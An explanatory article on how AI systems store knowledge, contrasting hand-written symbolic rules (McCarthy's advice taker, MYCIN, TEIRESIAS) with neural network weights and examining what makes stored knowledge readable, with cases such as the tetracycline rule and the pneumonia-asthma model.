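# Human-readable knowledge in AI systems and the case for and against writing it by hand

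## How an AI system can store what it knows

Knowledge representation is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with how a program stores information about the world and draws conclusions from it. The field has mainly used two kinds of store. A symbolic system holds statements in a formal language, such as "every penguin is a bird". Such knowledge is human-readable, meaning that an engineer can tell from it what the system treats as true. A neural network holds numbers, often billions of them, which a training procedure has adjusted, and an engineer can't tell what the network treats as true by reading them.

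For several decades, researchers wrote symbolic knowledge by hand. The strongest systems today are neural networks that learn from data. Most of the hand-written knowledge was readable, unlike most of what neural networks learn, so people who argue about whether to write a system's knowledge by hand often end up arguing about whether people need to read it.

### A program that improves by being told things

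The idea of keeping knowledge as a list of statements goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy. In *Programs with Common Sense*, first presented at a symposium in England in late 1958, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the advice taker. Its behavior would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making the statements would need to know little about how the program worked. In ordinary programming, the effect of a command depends on what came before it and on the state of the machine. The meaning of a declarative sentence depends much less on order, so an instructor can add statements later. The program can also combine a new sentence with what it already holds.

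McCarthy's plan had a store of premises and a separate "immediate deduction routine", which would take some of the premises and write down whatever followed from them in one step. The routine was to contain nothing specific to any subject. In his worked example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The premises include *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)* and *at(car, home)*, rules about where one can walk and drive, and a rule that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The routine would use these premises to derive an instruction to walk to the car.

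None of this had run on a machine yet, and in the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Among other things, he objected to the premise that "at" is transitive. If "at" means something like "in the immediate neighborhood of", he pointed out, transitivity would put everything in the neighborhood of everything else. He could find this fault without a working program because McCarthy had written the premise out.

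By the 1970s engineers had settled on names for the two parts, the knowledge base and the inference engine. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating infections. Its knowledge base held facts and associations about medicine, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C." Its inference engine applied those rules to a patient.

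*Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a later chapter of the same book, describes a test of how cleanly the engine was separated from the medical rules. In the fall of 1974, Bill van Melle replaced those rules with fifteen about a car horn, drawn from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. Roughly, one rule was to replace the relay if the horn is dead, the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, and a test lamp on the relay's green-wire terminal stays dark. The exercise supported the builders' belief that the engine would work on a new subject. It also revealed places where the code still assumed a medical subject, such as sometimes using "organism" as a synonym for "cause". The choice of drugs was a larger exception to the separation. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter, the team first wrote that part as ordinary program code, so MYCIN could not justify its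 choice of therapy in the way it justified its diagnoses.

### Facts, rules, networks and ontologies

A knowledge base of five statements is enough to show how the parts work. Here *x* stands for anything, and the arrow means "if ... then".

| No. | Statement | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every penguin is a bird | penguin(x) → bird(x) |
| 2 | Every bird flies | bird(x) → flies(x) |
| 3 | No penguin flies | penguin(x) → not flies(x) |
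| 4 | Tux is a penguin | penguin(Tux) |
| 5 | Every bird has feathers | bird(x) → feathered(x) |

Statement 4 is a fact: it concerns one particular individual. The others are rules, which apply to whatever meets their condition. Nobody has written down that Tux has feathers, but an inference engine can derive it:

1. "Tux is a penguin" meets the condition of "every penguin is a bird". The engine puts Tux in place of *x* and adds a new statement, "Tux is a bird".
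2. "Tux is a bird" meets the condition of "every bird has feathers". The engine makes the same substitution and adds "Tux has feathers".

Each step combines a substitution with *modus ponens*, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". McCarthy expected that combination to be the advice taker's only rule of inference. None of the steps uses the statements about flying.

Working from the data toward a conclusion in this way is called forward chaining. An engine can also start from the question, which is called backward chaining. To establish that Tux has feathers, it finds a rule that concludes "has feathers" and requires that Tux be a bird. It then finds a rule that concludes "is a bird" and requires that Tux be a penguin, a fact already in the store. The logic is the same, but the engine examines only the rules and facts relevant to the question. MYCIN mainly worked backward, which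 let it prompt the physician with relevant questions one at a time.

A semantic network stores the same content as a diagram, a set of nodes joined by labeled links. Tux connects to *penguin* by an "is a" link, *penguin* to *bird* by another, and *bird* to *feathers* by a "has" link. An engine concludes that Tux has feathers by following the links. The format comes from *Semantic Memory* (Quillian, 1966). Quillian wanted a memory that could answer questions nobody had anticipated when filling it. Given two English words, his program looked for paths from each that reached a common node, as paths from "cry" and "comfort" do, and composed English text to express the connection. A trained person built the network "primarily by hand", using a dictionary and common knowledge.

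MYCIN's builders tried a semantic network before they turned to rules. Semantic networks suit knowledge with a tidy hierarchy, which infectious disease lacked, and the builders struggled to get even a page or two of a medical textbook into one. Rules were also small enough to discuss one at a time. The physicians on the project could criticize a single rule, but they could not give a useful answer when asked to tell everything they knew.

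The two "is a" links in the Tux diagram mean different things. Tux is a member of the class of penguins, while the class of penguins is contained in the class of birds. An ontology makes such distinctions explicit. It is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. *Ontology* (Gruber, 2009) describes it as a set of definitions of classes, attributes and relationships, with constraints on how to use them consistently. An ontology would include "penguin is a subclass of bird", and a knowledge base would use the ontology's vocabulary to state "Tux is a penguin".

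### Weights

A neural network stores its knowledge in numbers called weights, which don't resemble any of the forms above. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are good enough.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks, each with 20,486 weights, that play a miniature version of Breakout, the arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. In a network produced by ordinary training, nearly all the weights are in use, and their median size is 0.08. An engineer can print every weight but won't find an entry for "move under the ball" among them. The paper describes the functions of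 individual components in such networks as "almost impossible to disentangle".

McCarthy recognized this difficulty in 1958. He wanted interesting changes in behavior to be simple to express, and he thought that "nerve nets" did not allow this, because a small change at a high level of abstraction has no simple counterpart in the net. An engineer can remove the claim that every bird has feathers from the five-statement knowledge base by deleting one line, but a network's weights contain no single line that states the claim.

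Neural networks, like symbolic systems, store knowledge separately from the program that uses it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. To stop contestants from hiding the arithmetic in the surrounding code, the rules require that the same code work for a different task when given different weights. Van Melle's car-horn experiment applied much the same test to MYCIN. A network can pass this test without being any easier to read, so separating knowledge from the program does not make the knowledge readable.

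### Design and content

An AI system can be divided into its design, which is the code that learns and reasons, and its content, which is what it has stored about the world. In MYCIN, the inference engine is part of the design and the medical rules are part of the content. In a neural network, the design is the arrangement of units and the training procedure, and the content is in the weights.

Ordinary learning changes what an AI system knows but not how it is designed. A network that has trained on a million games has different weights, but the procedure its engineers wrote for adjusting them is unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who was then at the Singularity Institute, used the name "seed AI" for a system that would also change its own design. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification,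 and recursive self-improvement". Self-improvement is recursive when the improved system uses its new ability to make the next improvement. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, has a narrower definition, in which the system rewrites its own source code without human intervention and probably starts with minimal intelligence.

Yudkowsky thought that even a primitive general intelligence would need a great deal of functional complexity, and he denied that a seed AI could bootstrap itself from an unintelligent core. He expected that early on it would be able to improve only small parts of itself, against clear measures of performance that its programmers supplied. On this view, the programmers' main job is to design the system.

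Douglas Lenat founded Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge by hand. According to the economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Lenat had concluded from an earlier program of his that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

### Who wrote it, and who can read it

Whether people can read an AI system's stored knowledge is a separate question from whether people or a learning process wrote it, and all four combinations exist.

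| | People can read it | People cannot read it as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote it** | The fifteen car-horn rules | An adding network whose weights a person set by hand |
| **A learning process wrote it** | A small decision tree | A network trained to play Breakout |

The least familiar of these is the network whose weights are set by hand. Papailiopoulos's contest for transformers that do 10-digit addition has separate categories for trained weights and "hand-coded" weights, which a contestant works out analytically. In the spring of 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, according to the contest page because hand-coded solutions don't have to be found by training. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains one contestant's 36-parameter network. The network keeps a running sum of the digits, each scaled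 by its power of ten, and then picks the output digit that leaves the smallest error. One of its parameters is a bias of −30, which keeps a certain decay close enough to exponential for the powers of ten to come out right. The explanation takes many paragraphs, and a reader who had only the 36 numbers would have to work out how the network uses them.

A decision tree is the opposite case. The learning algorithm takes a set of patient records, for example, and finds the question that best separates patients who had some outcome from those who did not. It then repeats this within each group. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that each node of such a tree might correspond to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A doctor can read and dispute that description, although no person chose the threshold. Lipton also warns that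 a deep enough tree, or an unwieldy enough list of rules, may be less transparent than a compact neural network, which is why the word "small" in the table matters.

Real systems do not always fit a single row, either. *Spec2Weights* (2026) traces a line of work back to Towell and Shavlik, who in 1994 compiled rules into a network's starting weights and then trained it, so both people and training shaped the result. More recently, Goworek and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write the weights of a Breakout network directly in a single reply, with no training and no tools. In the design they examined most closely, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models, each given the weights and the game's rules and working independently, translated that network into short programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. To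 explain this, *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that GPT-6 Astra first solved the task in symbols and then translated the solution into numbers, which would make the network a program in another notation. If that is right, trained networks are hard to read both because of their format and because of how training distributes what it learns.

A seed AI that learned its knowledge would belong in the bottom row of the table, but the definition of a seed AI does not determine which column it belongs in. Yudkowsky's condition of self-understanding requires the system to make sense of its own workings, and a system might do that even if no engineer could read its store of knowledge.

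## What it takes for stored knowledge to be readable

Several things have to go right before an engineer can read a system's stored knowledge, and each can go right or wrong separately. Four conditions cover most of what people argue about:

- Notation: an engineer who knows the format can divide the store into statements and see how each one is put together.
- Causation: the statements the engineer reads are the ones that produce the system's behavior.
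- Labels: the natural-language name on each symbol, such as "bird", matches what the symbol responds to.
- Survey: a person can look over enough of the store to predict what the system will conclude.

The five statements about Tux the penguin meet all four, as long as the person typing in the facts uses the label "penguin" for penguins. Whether the label fits depends on that person because the knowledge base has no camera.

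The notation condition is the easiest to meet, but it is not enough on its own. Suppose a bank approved loans using ten thousand written rules, then handed the decisions to a neural network and kept the old file. Any programmer can still parse the rules, but the bank's decisions no longer come from them, some of the loan categories have changed meaning, and the file is too long for anyone to work out what it implies about a given applicant.

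### Statements that cause the behavior

A comment in a computer program is text for human readers that the computer skips. It can be clear, accurate and short without having any influence on what the program does. In his doctoral dissertation at MIT in 1982, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith set out a stronger role for readable structures, which he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, reproduces two versions of it. One is a single long sentence, which breaks down as follows:

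1. The hypothesis covers "any mechanically embodied intelligent process". Smith was making a claim about every intelligent machine, however its engineers had built it.
2. Such a process contains "structural ingredients", parts that someone examining the machine could pick out.
3. These are parts that "we as external observers naturally take to represent a propositional account" of what the process knows. People looking at the machine read them as sentences, each of them true or false.
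4. The parts do their work "independent of such external semantical attribution". The machine runs the same way however people interpret them.
5. Their role is "formal but causal and essential". It is formal because the machine responds only to the shape of the structures. It is causal because the structures bring about the behavior that displays the knowledge, and essential because that behavior depends on them.

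In the other version, an intelligent process consists only "in part" of sentence-like structures, and a separate internal process "computes with" them. In MYCIN, the medical rules were the structures and the inference engine was the separate process.

A comment in a program satisfies the clause about observers, but it has no effect on what the program does, so it fails the clause about causes. The weights of a network trained to play Breakout produce every move of the paddle, but they have no labels, do not divide into statements, and are too numerous for anyone to work through. Causation is therefore the only one of the four conditions they meet. If some trained networks are intelligent, Smith's claim about all intelligent machines holds only if those networks' weights contain sentence-like structures that observers could recognize. Whether or not every intelligent machine fits the hypothesis,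 it is still a useful description of what an engineer wants from a readable system.

An engineer can test whether a statement causes a system's behavior by changing it and checking whether the behavior changes. If someone deletes "every bird has feathers" from the knowledge base about Tux, the engine no longer concludes that Tux has feathers, whereas deleting a comment changes nothing. The two short programs that language models translated from the Breakout network GPT-6 Astra wrote are like comments. The network runs without them, and if someone altered its weights, the programs would still describe the old version.

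Even when a program runs on the same rules people read, readers may miss part of what determines its behavior. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN and later built a program to teach medical students from its rules, gives an example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). A rule about alcoholic patients has five conditions, of which the fourth is that the patient is over 17 and the fifth is that the patient is an alcoholic. The order of these two makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked conditions in order, so putting age first kept it from asking whether a small child drank. Nothing in the rule recorded that purpose, and an engineer who swapped the two conditions would have changed the questions the program asked without changing the rule's logical meaning. The first three conditions, which concerned the kind of infection and the evidence available, controlled the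 order in which MYCIN pursued its goals. Clancey concluded that the people who wrote the rules had been using them partly as a programming language.

### Replacing every label with a random string

If a machine responds only to the shape of its symbols, their labels are there for people. An engineer can test how much readers rely on the labels by consistently replacing each one with its own meaningless string and asking what a stranger could still work out. The five statements appear below with their labels replaced, along with a second reading that fits just as well.

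| Original statement | After renaming | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every penguin is a bird | G1(x) → G2(x) | Every electric car is a car |
| Every bird flies | G2(x) → G3(x) | Every car burns fuel |
| No penguin flies | G1(x) → not G3(x) | No electric car burns fuel |
| Tux is a penguin | G1(G4) | The car outside is an electric car |
| Every bird has feathers | G2(x) → G5(x) | Every car has wheels |

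The engine still derives G5(G4) in the same two steps. A stranger can see that every G1 is a G2 and that the store supports conflicting conclusions about whether G4 is a G3, but cannot tell whether the subject is penguins or cars.

The test comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". McDermott objected to programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics, and then took the names as evidence of what the parts did. In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he advised a programmer to call the main loop "G0034" instead, and then try to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Mitchell points out that researchers also name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, which leads to headlines saying computers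 are better than people at "reading".

*Truly Part of You*, an essay by Yudkowsky, quotes another of McDermott's examples, a semantic network in which HAPPINESS has an "is a" link to STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing key names with gensyms, meaningless names that the programming language Lisp generates. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND leaves only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

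In McDermott's test, the programmer checked whether he still admired his system. Yudkowsky made the test stricter by renaming every symbol and asking whether anyone could work out what the symbols had meant. He wrote in 2002 that if all the tokens in a semantic network had random new names, no one could deduce whether G0025 had been "hamburger" or "chair".

Not every symbolic store fails this test. Yudkowsky's own contrast was a knowledge base of arithmetic facts, such as "two and two make four", which he thought even a Martian could identify from the code. It is easy to see why. Take a table of sums of whole numbers with every numeral renamed:

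1. One token leaves every other token unchanged when added to it. That token is zero.
2. Among the rest, exactly one never appears as the sum of two nonzero tokens. That token is one.
3. Adding one to itself gives two, adding one again gives three, and so on until every numeral has its name back.

Unlike numbers, which can be identified by the pattern of their sums, the symbol "penguin" can't be identified by the pattern of links around it, at least in a small network. It stands for penguins because of its connection to actual birds, which researchers call grounding.

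Yudkowsky's claim is probably too strong for a very large network. The electric-car reading fits five statements, but it fails once someone adds "every bird hatches from an egg". Few readings would fit a million statements, so a patient reader who already knew about hamburgers and chairs could likely restore many of the names. But that reader would be using their own knowledge of the world, which the program doesn't have.

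Labels can also mislead readers while they are still in place. Clancey found that as people added rules to MYCIN, the meaning of "significance" grew to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. He called this concept broadening. MYCIN could still give correct advice because its rules linked the right data to the right conclusions, but anyone reading "significant disease" had to guess which sense the rule's author had meant. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar problem. A rule might conclude with a certainty factor of 0.4 that E. coli was causing the infection. That number looks like a measure of how strongly the evidence points to E. coli, but Clancey found that in rules about causes, certainty factors generally mixed probability with a judgment of costs and benefits.

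### The dispute over the sprinkler network

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI researcher John Wentworth turns the renaming test into an argument about neural networks. He starts from a well-known example of a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. In the example, the season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, which makes it slippery.

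Wentworth argued that this model looks easy to understand mostly because of its labels. The mathematics does not use them. The same diagram could describe a person whose bedroom temperature and exercise both depend on the season, whose sleep depends on both, and whose productivity the next day depends on sleep. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would leave the model's content unchanged but make it look far less clear.

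Wentworth agreed that causal models aren't meant to solve the problem of connecting labels to the world, but he held that making this connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". A typical success in interpreting a neural network would be finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees. An engineer who finds a node labeled "tree" in a probabilistic model still has to establish that it tracks trees, because the label doesn't show this. Wentworth concluded that models built from logic or probability are no more interpretable than neural networks. He suggested that it may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because at least nobody imagines they know what an unlabeled node means.

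Wentworth's argument about labels is convincing, but his conclusion follows only if the condition about labels matters so much more than the others that differences in those hardly count. A neuron might respond to trees every time even though later layers didn't use its output, in a network with billions of weights that nobody could survey or divide into statements. "Tree" would be an accurate label for that neuron, and the engineer who found it would still know almost nothing about what the network would do.

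Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, made that point in a reply to Wentworth's post. He agreed that the post made "a true and important point", but thought the title was too strong. Suppose deep learning needs N unlabeled parameters to solve some problem and a probabilistic program needs M. Byrnes found it plausible that M is smaller than N, perhaps much smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, it is plainly right to call the probabilistic program more interpretable. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the claim may still be true in a sense, but it is misleading because nobody can interpret either one.

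The sprinkler network is at the small end of this scale. If the season has four values and every other variable has two, the network needs 17 independent probabilities, compared with 63 for a table of every combination of values. A person can go through 17 numbers in a few minutes, with or without labels. Byrnes proposed the title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too". He expected a probabilistic model with general intelligence to have billions of unlabeled nodes and connections inferred from data.

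Another commenter on the post attributed the difference to the "learning" in "deep learning". The commenter argued that people could interpret a neural network if an engineer chose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. By the same reasoning, logical and probabilistic models look clear because people usually write them by hand. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote fits this account, since two language models could translate it into short programs. But that network also had very few nonzero weights, which may be why they could translate it.

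Another commenter argued that a Bayesian network has an advantage even without labels. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known inference procedure on a large Bayesian network hidden in its weights, they would have made a great deal of progress, even if they understood none of the nodes. An engineer who builds a Bayesian network starts with that knowledge. In terms of the four conditions, the engineer can already parse the notation and knows how the program uses it. The person replying partly agreed, but countered that both kinds of network, considered apart from the inference procedure, are circuits that limit which parts can affect which.

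### How much a person can survey

Byrnes's numbers are mainly relevant to the survey condition. Labels would help with a large model, but somebody has to supply them, and another participant in the discussion remarked that no one will come up with a billion labels. One participant imagined a program that learned a model of the whole world, from "tires are usually black" to when a particular inequality might help with a mathematics problem. It is hard to see how an algorithm could find English names for all the intermediate parts of such a model.

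The writer Gwern claimed that "any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." A commenter who works on probabilistic programming disagreed, citing the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz. All three are large symbolic models of some part of the world, too complex for any one person to understand fully, but the commenter considered them far more interpretable than learned networks. These are good counterexamples. However, people designed all three, and the commenter conceded that getting a program to build such models itself was still at an early stage.

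The examples also show why the survey condition requires only "enough" of the store. A person can predict how RenderMan will draw a shadow without reading all of it if they can find the relevant part and be confident that nothing elsewhere interferes. The second requirement is harder to meet. An engineer who read only that Tux is a penguin, that penguins are birds and that birds fly would expect the system to conclude that Tux flies. They would miss the rule that no penguin flies, which might be anywhere in the file. MYCIN's rules were short and close to English, but when Clancey reorganized them into a successor called NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who wrote them to work out how they fitted together.

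A person can also predict a system's output without being able to read the system. Someone could run the 36-parameter adding network by hand, multiplying and summing, and get the right digits without knowing what any parameter was for. A person could do the same with a tiny network trained to imitate a larger one, but the tiny network would meet only the survey condition, because it would have no statements or labels and the larger one would run without it.

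### A rule that reads clearly and gives no reason

A rule can meet all four conditions without showing why it is correct. One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline," which is an antibiotic. The notation is plain, the words have their ordinary meanings, the rule keeps the program from recommending the drug, and anyone can predict its effect. In April 1975, a few months after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" He later recalled that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct (Clancey, 1993, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*).

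The reason takes several steps, which Clancey later reconstructed:

1. In a young child, tetracycline binds chemically in the growing bones.
2. The child's permanent teeth become discolored.
3. People regard blackened teeth as an undesirable change to the body.
4. So a physician should not give the drug.

MYCIN contained only the first condition and the final advice, without the steps between them. The physicians hadn't left those steps out deliberately. When Clancey asked physicians to defend rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they explained the rules so slowly and tentatively that they clearly didn't go through that reasoning when treating patients. The steps rarely change from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to think about them.

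The missing steps matter when a case is unusual. Discolored teeth won't kill a child, but an infection might, and a doctor who knows why the rule exists can decide to break it. MYCIN did not store that reason, so an engineer could not learn it from the rules. Clancey's other example was a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus there. Someone who understood how the disease spreads could explain how people who had never visited the valley caught it, but MYCIN's rules could not diagnose them.

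Engineers could add reasons to a knowledge base, as Clancey wanted, but each reason has its own explanation, so there is no natural place to stop. For tetracycline, the chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. A written reason can also be wrong. Teachers told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped the students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, although the rule is still useful.

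Clancey labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He had also come to think that a system's transparency depends partly on the practices of the people who use it. A physician trained in infectious disease could supply the reason for the tetracycline rule from memory, but a computer scientist could not. Readable knowledge lets an engineer see which claims a system relies on, but the engineer usually needs to know something about the subject already to judge whether those claims are true.

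### Some hard cases

| Case | Notation | Causation | Labels | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statements about Tux, with random names | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but only in terms of G1 to G5 |
| An accurate comment in a program | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until someone changes the program |
| The short programs translated from GPT-6 Astra's network | Yes | No | Depends on the names in the translation | Yes, in every state tested |
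| The tetracycline rule by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the reason is missing |
| MYCIN's rules as a whole | Yes | Mostly, but the order of conditions matters too | Partly, since "significance" drifted | Hard for anyone but the authors |
| The sprinkler network | Yes | Yes | Unknown until someone checks them against a real sidewalk | Yes |
| A Bayesian network with a billion learned nodes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
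| A neuron that responds to trees, in a large network | No | Only if later layers use it | Yes | No |
| The 36-parameter adding network | No | Yes | None | Yes, by calculation |
| A network trained to play Breakout | No | Yes | None | No |

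## How readable knowledge helps engineers find and fix errors

When a system with a readable store gives a wrong answer, an engineer can usually work back from the answer to the statement behind it. Suppose the knowledge base about Tux did not yet contain the rule that no penguin flies, and the engine concluded that Tux flies. The repair would go like this:

1. The engineer notices that the answer is wrong.
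2. The engineer asks for a trace, which is a list of the statements the engine used. It used "Tux is a penguin", "every penguin is a bird" and "every bird flies".
3. The engineer checks these one at a time and finds that "every bird flies" is false.
4. The engineer changes it to "every bird that is not a penguin flies".
5. The engineer asks about Tux again, and also reruns old questions that the system used to answer correctly.

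Asking the old questions again matters, though it is easy to skip, because a more accurate rule can still break something that worked. Suppose the store also contains a robin called Ruby. Before the edit, the engine concluded that Ruby flies. The new rule also requires the fact that Ruby is not a penguin, which nobody has written down. Unless the engine treats whatever it can't derive as false, it no longer concludes that Ruby flies. An automatic check for contradictions would miss the problem, because the store contains none.

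### Asking MYCIN why and how

Whenever MYCIN asked a physician a question during a consultation, the physician could type WHY to see a trace of its reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in a hospital. In reply to WHY, the program printed its current goal, which was to find the category of the organism, and the rule that connected the question to that goal. It separated the rule's one open condition from those it had already established: the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in a hospital, the rule would give strong evidence (a certainty factor of 0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a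 family that includes E. coli.

Typing WHY again moved the explanation up one level. MYCIN was trying to determine the category because another rule used it to identify the organism. Typing HOW moved the explanation down, to show how MYCIN had reached a conclusion. When the physician asked how it had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program cited a rule that assigned a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to growth only without oxygen. When the physician asked how it had established the result of the staining test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

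To answer these questions, MYCIN kept a record called a history tree. Each node represented a goal and held the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried. The tree also showed whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. To explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, it found the rules that would have led there and reported what had kept them from succeeding.

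MYCIN generated the English in these explanations from the rules themselves. Its builders wrote every rule using a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so the program could also translate newly added rules. Unlike a programmer's comments, these translations could not go out of date, because the program made them from the same stored expressions that its inference engine ran.

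MYCIN's explanations depended on less readable parts of the system. Its explanation routines did not examine the inference engine's code. Programmers had built their own understanding of the engine into each routine, so if someone changed the engine, the routines could describe its behavior wrongly. A trace also contained only what was in the rules, so a physician who traced a recommendation back to the tetracycline rule would find the age limit but not the reason for it, which is the drug's effect on teeth. Clancey thought that writing down the knowledge behind the rules would make the system easier to modify as well as to understand, since a person changing a rule needs to know what it is for.

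### Correcting rules in conversation with TEIRESIAS

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands helped with finding faults, but physicians still needed a programmer to fix them. Randall Davis, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to do the programmer's part. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session from December 18, 1975, in which Davis acted as the expert. He had deliberately introduced the fault to be fixed by deleting one of MYCIN's rules.

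MYCIN had just concluded that a patient's blood infection was probably due to E. coli or to Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The expert replied that Pseudomonas should not be on the list and that two other organisms, Klebsiella pneumoniae and a type of Proteus, were missing. TEIRESIAS then led the search:

1. It displayed the rule that had concluded Pseudomonas. One of the rule's conditions was that the category of the organism was unknown.
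2. The expert said that the rule was correct but should not have applied to this patient, because MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. It should have concluded Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have led to that conclusion, and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert said that both rules were correct and had been right to fail.
4. That left only one explanation, a missing rule. TEIRESIAS asked for a rule that would let it conclude that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.

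TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for knowledge that would have avoided one particular mistake, with all the facts of the case on the screen. Davis contrasts this with asking "What should I know about the patient?", which experts find hard to answer because much of what they know is informal and they may never have put it into words.

The expert typed a rule with two conditions: the patient's infection was a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood), and the site of the culture was one that is normally sterile. TEIRESIAS had only simple methods for interpreting English and turned the two conditions into four. It then translated its version back into English, and the expert saw the mistake there and corrected it. Next, TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with the existing rules. Most rules about the category that mentioned the site and the infection also mentioned where the organism had entered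 the body, so TEIRESIAS offered to add a condition about that. It took the value, the gastrointestinal tract, from the patient's record, and the expert accepted the addition.

Before storing the rule, TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for his reason for adding it, which it saved with his name, the date and the case. MYCIN's experts had sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and nobody could say why it was there. TEIRESIAS then reran the consultation with the earlier answers, and this time the list was E. coli, Klebsiella and Proteus. The new rule had corrected all three errors. Once MYCIN had determined the category, the Pseudomonas rule no longer applied, and a different rule used the category to infer the two missing organisms.

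The example is simpler than most real debugging. Davis acknowledged that it worked well because he had created the fault by removing a single rule, and he thought the method best suited to a nearly finished knowledge base. TEIRESIAS relied on the inference engine being correct. It also reran only the consultation in which the error had appeared, so it would not have detected whether the new rule made the advice worse for another patient. Davis called that a difficult problem that he had considered only briefly. The condition about the gastrointestinal tract illustrates the danger, since TEIRESIAS suggested it partly because the value made the rule work for the patient at hand, and Davis noted that the right condition might be more general.

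### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

The expert in Davis's session knew that the answer was wrong before he looked at any rules. In a mid-1990s study of pneumonia, researchers found a dangerous error by reading a rule, before anyone had used a model to advise on a patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened.

The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. They trained several kinds of model on patients' records, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of the patient a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient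 who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would give 0.5.

Another of the methods learned rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read what it learned, and one of its rules was *HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)*. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the study, points out that nobody needs a medical background to question that. The researchers asked the doctors on the project about it at their next meeting. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data, and the explanation went as follows:

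1. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in a patient with pneumonia.
2. Hospitals therefore usually admitted these patients, often directly to intensive care.
3. The care worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population of pneumonia patients.
4. The records showed who had asthma and who survived, so a learning program found that asthma went with survival.

Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

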